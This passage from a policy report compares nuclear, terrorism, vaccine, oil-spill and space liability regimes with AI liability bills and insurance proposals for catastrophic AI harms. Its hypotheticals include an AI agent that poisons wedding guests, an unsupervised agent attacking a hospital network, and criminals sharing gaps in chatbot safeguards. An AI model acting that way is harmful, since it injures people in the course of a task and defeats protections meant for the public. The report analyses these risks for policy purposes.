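If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the U.S. Code requires the president to send Congress, within 90 days, a plan for full compensation. Congress has promised in the statute to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary", and it could tax reactor operators to raise the money. But the statute sets no amount, and a later Congress could decide that very little action is necessary.

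The $16.3 billion could also take more than six years to collect, because an operator owes at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion a year across the whole pool. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, which later premiums would repay with interest. A court must approve any payments beyond 15% of the liability limit, about $2.4 billion here, partly so that the first claimants don't use up money needed by people whose cancers appear years later.

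Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. A Congressional Research Service comparison with Fukushima gives them some support. That accident has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims would probably collect less, and later, from a bankrupt power company.

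No accident has yet needed the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, before any court had decided who was at fault.

### When the operator loses its defences

State law determines whether victims must prove carelessness, except in the most serious accidents. If the NRC finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator can't argue that it was careful, that a victim was partly to blame, or that a victim who sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause sued too late. Victims must still prove that radiation caused their injuries, which is difficult for common cancers.

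The NRC must find both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage outside the plant. Under *Criterion II* in the Code of Federal Regulations, damage is substantial if the accident kills or hospitalizes at least five people outside the plant within 30 days, or if it causes $5 million in damage, a figure that dates from 1968.

Nuclear law also has a casualty threshold, and crossing it helps the victims. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator loses protection at five casualties, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Illinois SB 3444 would instead have protected the defendant once 100 people were dead or seriously injured.

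The waiver is harder to trigger than it appears from the number alone. In April 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify because too little radiation had escaped.

### The international conventions

Most other countries with nuclear plants follow a simpler rule. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, the plant's operator is liable without proof of fault, and victims can sue only the operator, an arrangement called channelling. A manufacturer whose faulty valve caused a meltdown would owe the victims nothing, and the operator could recover money from the manufacturer only if their contract provided for it or the manufacturer had intended the damage. The operator is exempt from liability for damage caused by war, but not for damage caused by terrorism.

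Victims know whom to sue, and insurers don't each have to set aside money for the same accident. But a careless supplier doesn't pay for its mistakes unless its contract with the operator requires it to.

The Paris Convention and its supplement divide compensation for a nuclear accident into layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's government and €300 million from the member governments together. The total of €1.5 billion would cover 5% of the damage from a €30 billion accident. But these are minimum amounts, and some countries, including Germany, don't limit the operator's liability.

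The United States belongs to a separate convention with an international fund. The NRC expects that fund to provide up to about $57 million after an American accident, or about 0.2% of the damage in the $30 billion example.

### Terrorism, medicines, oil and satellites

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 supports insurers instead of making anyone liable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers paid out $32.5 billion and then began to drop terrorism from their policies, which delayed construction projects whose lenders required the cover. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses.

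The Treasury secretary must first certify an attack as an act of terrorism, and insured losses must exceed $200 million across the industry. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would bear

$200 million + 0.20 × $500 million = $300 million,

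and the Treasury would pay $400 million. The Treasury can later recover money through a surcharge on policyholders across the country. Payments under the programme stop at $100 billion a year.

This might help after some AI-assisted attacks, because the certification rules don't depend on what tools the attackers used. But the victims or their employers need a policy that covers the loss, and many policies exclude chemical and biological weapons. An act of terrorism must also be committed by an "individual or individuals" trying to coerce the public or influence the government. The man who poisoned the wedding guests in Sacramento had no such aim, and an AI agent that attacked a hospital network with nobody directing it is probably not an individual.

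The PREP Act of 2005 is the closest existing law to SB 3444, because it removes claims that victims would otherwise have. Once the health secretary issues a declaration about a threat such as a pandemic, people injured by a covered vaccine or drug can't sue its maker, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Unlike SB 3444, the act provides a federal fund that pays medical costs, some lost income and a death benefit of roughly $450,000, without proof of fault. But claimants normally have one year to apply and must produce strong medical evidence, and the programme has approved only a small share of the claims over covid vaccines.

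Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the owner or operator of a leaking ship or facility must pay without proof of fault, up to a limit that doesn't apply if it was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Owners and operators must show in advance that they could pay. A trust fund, funded mostly by a tax on oil, covers valid claims that the polluter doesn't pay, up to its own limit for each spill. The act covers cleanup, property damage and lost earnings, but not deaths, so the families of the 11 workers killed on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 had to rely on other laws.

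The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a state that launches an object into space liable for any damage the object does on the ground, without limit and regardless of fault. The victim's government brings the claim. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. US law also requires launch companies to insure against the "maximum probable loss", up to $500 million, so a regulator has to estimate how bad a plausible accident could be.

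| Regime | What triggers it | Who pays | Must victims prove fault? | How much | Who covers the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Any nuclear incident | The plant's insurers, then all large reactor operators | Depends on state law; no after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | About $16.3 billion | Congress, if it chooses |
| Paris Convention and supplement | Damage from a nuclear accident | Operator, then governments | No | At least €1.5 billion | Varies by country |
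| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Certified attack; over $200 million in insured losses for federal money | Insurers and the Treasury | No, because they claim on insurance policies | Policy limits; $100 billion a year in total | Nobody |
| PREP Act | Injury from a covered vaccine, drug or device | Federal fund | No | Fixed benefits | Maker, only after wilful misconduct |
| Oil Pollution Act | Oil spill | Owner or operator | No | Limited, unless the polluter was grossly negligent or broke safety rules | Trust fund, up to a limit |
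| Space Liability Convention | Damage on the ground | Launching state | No | No limit | Not needed |
| California SB 53 | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Whoever ordinary law makes liable | Usually | Whatever the defendant owns or has insured | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Developer, only if it fails the bill's conditions | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published and followed its protocol | Whatever the developer owns or has insured | Nobody |

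The nuclear model would change how much the families could recover for Dogwood's broken weapons filter, which led to 120 deaths and $600 million in losses. If five developers belonged to a scheme like Price-Anderson's, Dogwood's insurers would pay $500 million and the five developers would pay $20 million each. If the scheme also required them to waive their defences, the families would collect the full $600 million without having to prove carelessness. Under ordinary negligence law the same claims were worth $240 million on average, and under SB 3444 they would have been worth nothing.

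### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

A developer can buy insurance without a law that requires it, but nobody sells enough. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* puts OpenAI's reported cover at roughly $300 million. That would just about cover compensation for the 60 wedding guests, provided earlier lawsuits hadn't used it up. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of liability cover if they could, but that it doesn't exist, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

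Businesses that use AI may soon have less insurance cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that large insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording released its first exclusions for generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. The main form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI from a business's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026.

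An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it, and CSIS notes that most existing policies still appear to cover AI. But the effect on victims could still be large. The caterer whose AI agent poisoned the wedding guests had $5 million of insurance. If its next policy contains an exclusion like this, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the families could collect only from the caterer's own assets.

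Ordinary American insurance policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but that is because the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover. The AI exclusions remove protection without replacing it.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover designed for AI. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. CSIS found that the highest limits available were $25 million to $50 million. Many cyber policies now explicitly cover attacks that involve AI, though sometimes only for a fraction of the policy's limit, and they may not pay if a company's own AI agent does the damage using valid passwords.

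Insurers mainly fear that one fault will produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one provider's error.

### Proposals to copy the nuclear model

Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has made the most detailed case for borrowing from nuclear law. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models be strictly and exclusively liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability. Exclusive liability is closer to the international nuclear conventions than to Price-Anderson, which lets victims sue suppliers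 too.

Trout argues that a liability cap doesn't necessarily favor developers, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. If a company is worth $10 billion and the law makes it insure $50 billion of liability, victims can collect more than before, even though the company's liability is now capped. This argument is convincing only if the cap is well above what the developer could pay by itself and someone actually sells the insurance. If a legislature set a low cap to keep premiums affordable, the result would be much closer to SB 3444.

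He also expects insurance to correct a bias in the race to build powerful models, since the developer that moves fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the danger. Having to pay a large premium would make that developer take account of a risk it would otherwise ignore as negligible.

Insurers would then have reason to inspect developers and demand safeguards, and there is some evidence from nuclear power that this works. Operators that belong to the industry's own insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety advice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and two senior executives lost their jobs.

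Insurance does little of this unless developers are liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, addressed to the expert group Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Premiums reflect what insurers expect to pay, so if a statute like SB 3444 barred most claims, even compulsory insurance would cost developers little and give insurers little reason to check on them.

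*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory government programme for risks that no insurer could cover. Developers above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts expect a model of that size to be. Trout wants the fee to reflect risk more closely than Price-Anderson's old indemnity fee of $30 a year per thousand kilowatts, which gave nuclear operators no reason to run their plants more carefully.

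The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models and would like the fee to be low. Trout would use a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of experts choose an answer that they predicted only 15% would choose, its information score is

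ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 0.69,

and an answer that is less common than predicted gets a negative score. The method relies on people tending to overestimate how many others share their own view, so an honest answer is usually the best bet if most others are honest as well. Trout would leave a developer's own answer out of the calculation of its fee.

Part of the revenue would fund safety research, under a formula that favours projects supported by several developers. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

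This programme would charge developers before a disaster, which courts mostly can't do. Trout prefers it to Gabriel Weil's proposal for larger punitive damages partly because he thinks a fee would make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. But both proposals depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows and which paying experts to be honest won't reveal.

Weil has also proposed catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes (Reti and Weil 2026, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*). Investors would put money into a separate account and receive a high return. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would go to pay for it. A developer with better safety practices would pay investors less.

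They assume that the bonds would lose 2% a year on average and that investors would want four to six times that amount on top, so developers would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support

$50 million ÷ 0.14 ≈ $357 million to $50 million ÷ 0.10 = $500 million.

That is enough for the wedding but not for Dogwood's victims. The bonds are also expensive, since the developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

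The account must also open at the right time. If it opens only after a court awards damages, victims could go unpaid for years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would open it sooner. But that trigger could miss a nerve agent attack, because the model involved need not control any resources.

### Would the nuclear model work for AI?

Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can price the risk of an AI catastrophe without past cases, because nuclear insurers faced the same problem. By the 1970s, they put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per year of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while the estimate in a government study had been 1 in 20,000. Insurers can also test an AI model by attacking its safeguards, but they can't test a reactor by causing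 a meltdown.

Tests are useful, but they measure only the model as it was when tested. A reactor built in 1975 was much the same machine in 1985, whereas an AI developer may release several models in a year, and a new way around the safeguards can make last month's test worthless. Insurers might manage this with constant monitoring, as some now do for cyber risks. They would also find it easier to price the chance that a filter fails than the chance that someone who gets past it then kills 60 people.

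It's harder to choose one defendant for an AI disaster than for a nuclear accident. A nuclear plant has a licensed operator who controls a fixed site, but an AI disaster may involve the developer as well as the companies that fine-tune the model, build it into software and put it to use. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that the right model for AI is civilian plants, not nuclear weapons, but this doesn't make it easier to choose a defendant.

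Trout would make the developer exclusively liable, because it usually knows most about the model's dangers and can fix them for every user at once. That fits the case of Dogwood, whose own engineer broke the filter. It fits the catering case less well, because it would protect a caterer that ignored every instruction and let an untested agent buy ingredients. It also fits open-weight models badly, because a developer would have to insure copies that strangers had changed. Price-Anderson's approach, in which victims can sue anyone responsible but one pool pays, might work better. The pool could then recover money from whoever had been careless.

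Someone would also have to decide which disasters count. The NRC can measure radiation at a plant's boundary, but the evidence that a chatbot taught someone to make a toxin may exist only on the developer's servers and the attacker's laptop. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what an "AI incident" is, and the difficulties with SB 53's definition suggest there would be many.

Insurance can cover deliberate attacks, even though it is meant for accidents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists randomness first among its conditions for an insurable risk, but an attack can be an accident from the point of view of the insured company, which neither wanted nor planned it. Price-Anderson covers sabotage, and the terrorism programme exists only for deliberate attacks. The difficulty is that attackers, unlike hurricanes, learn from one another. A criminal who finds a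 gap in a chatbot's safeguards may post it online for others to use.

A pool as big as the nuclear industry's would still cover only a small part of some losses. In the $500 billion pathogen disaster that would bankrupt Dogwood, it would give each of the 100,000 families about $163,000, or 3% of its loss. Even that pool would be difficult to build, because the nuclear industry spreads the cost over 95 reactors and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers would have to promise about $3 billion each to match the reactor operators' $15 billion.

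The pool's members might also be unable to pay. After an AI catastrophe, the government might suspend several developers' models, and investors might abandon the industry just as each member's $3 billion payment came due. Most nuclear reactors, by contrast, would probably keep running and earning money after an accident at another reactor.

That leaves the government. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic losses, like Price-Anderson's, and introduce it in stages. Critics could fairly object that the public would be subsidising some of the world's most valuable companies. But after a disaster on this scale, the government would almost certainly pay for relief even if it had never agreed to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a promise made in advance lets the government ask for something in exchange, such as security requirements, disclosure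 or regular payments, while it still has bargaining power.
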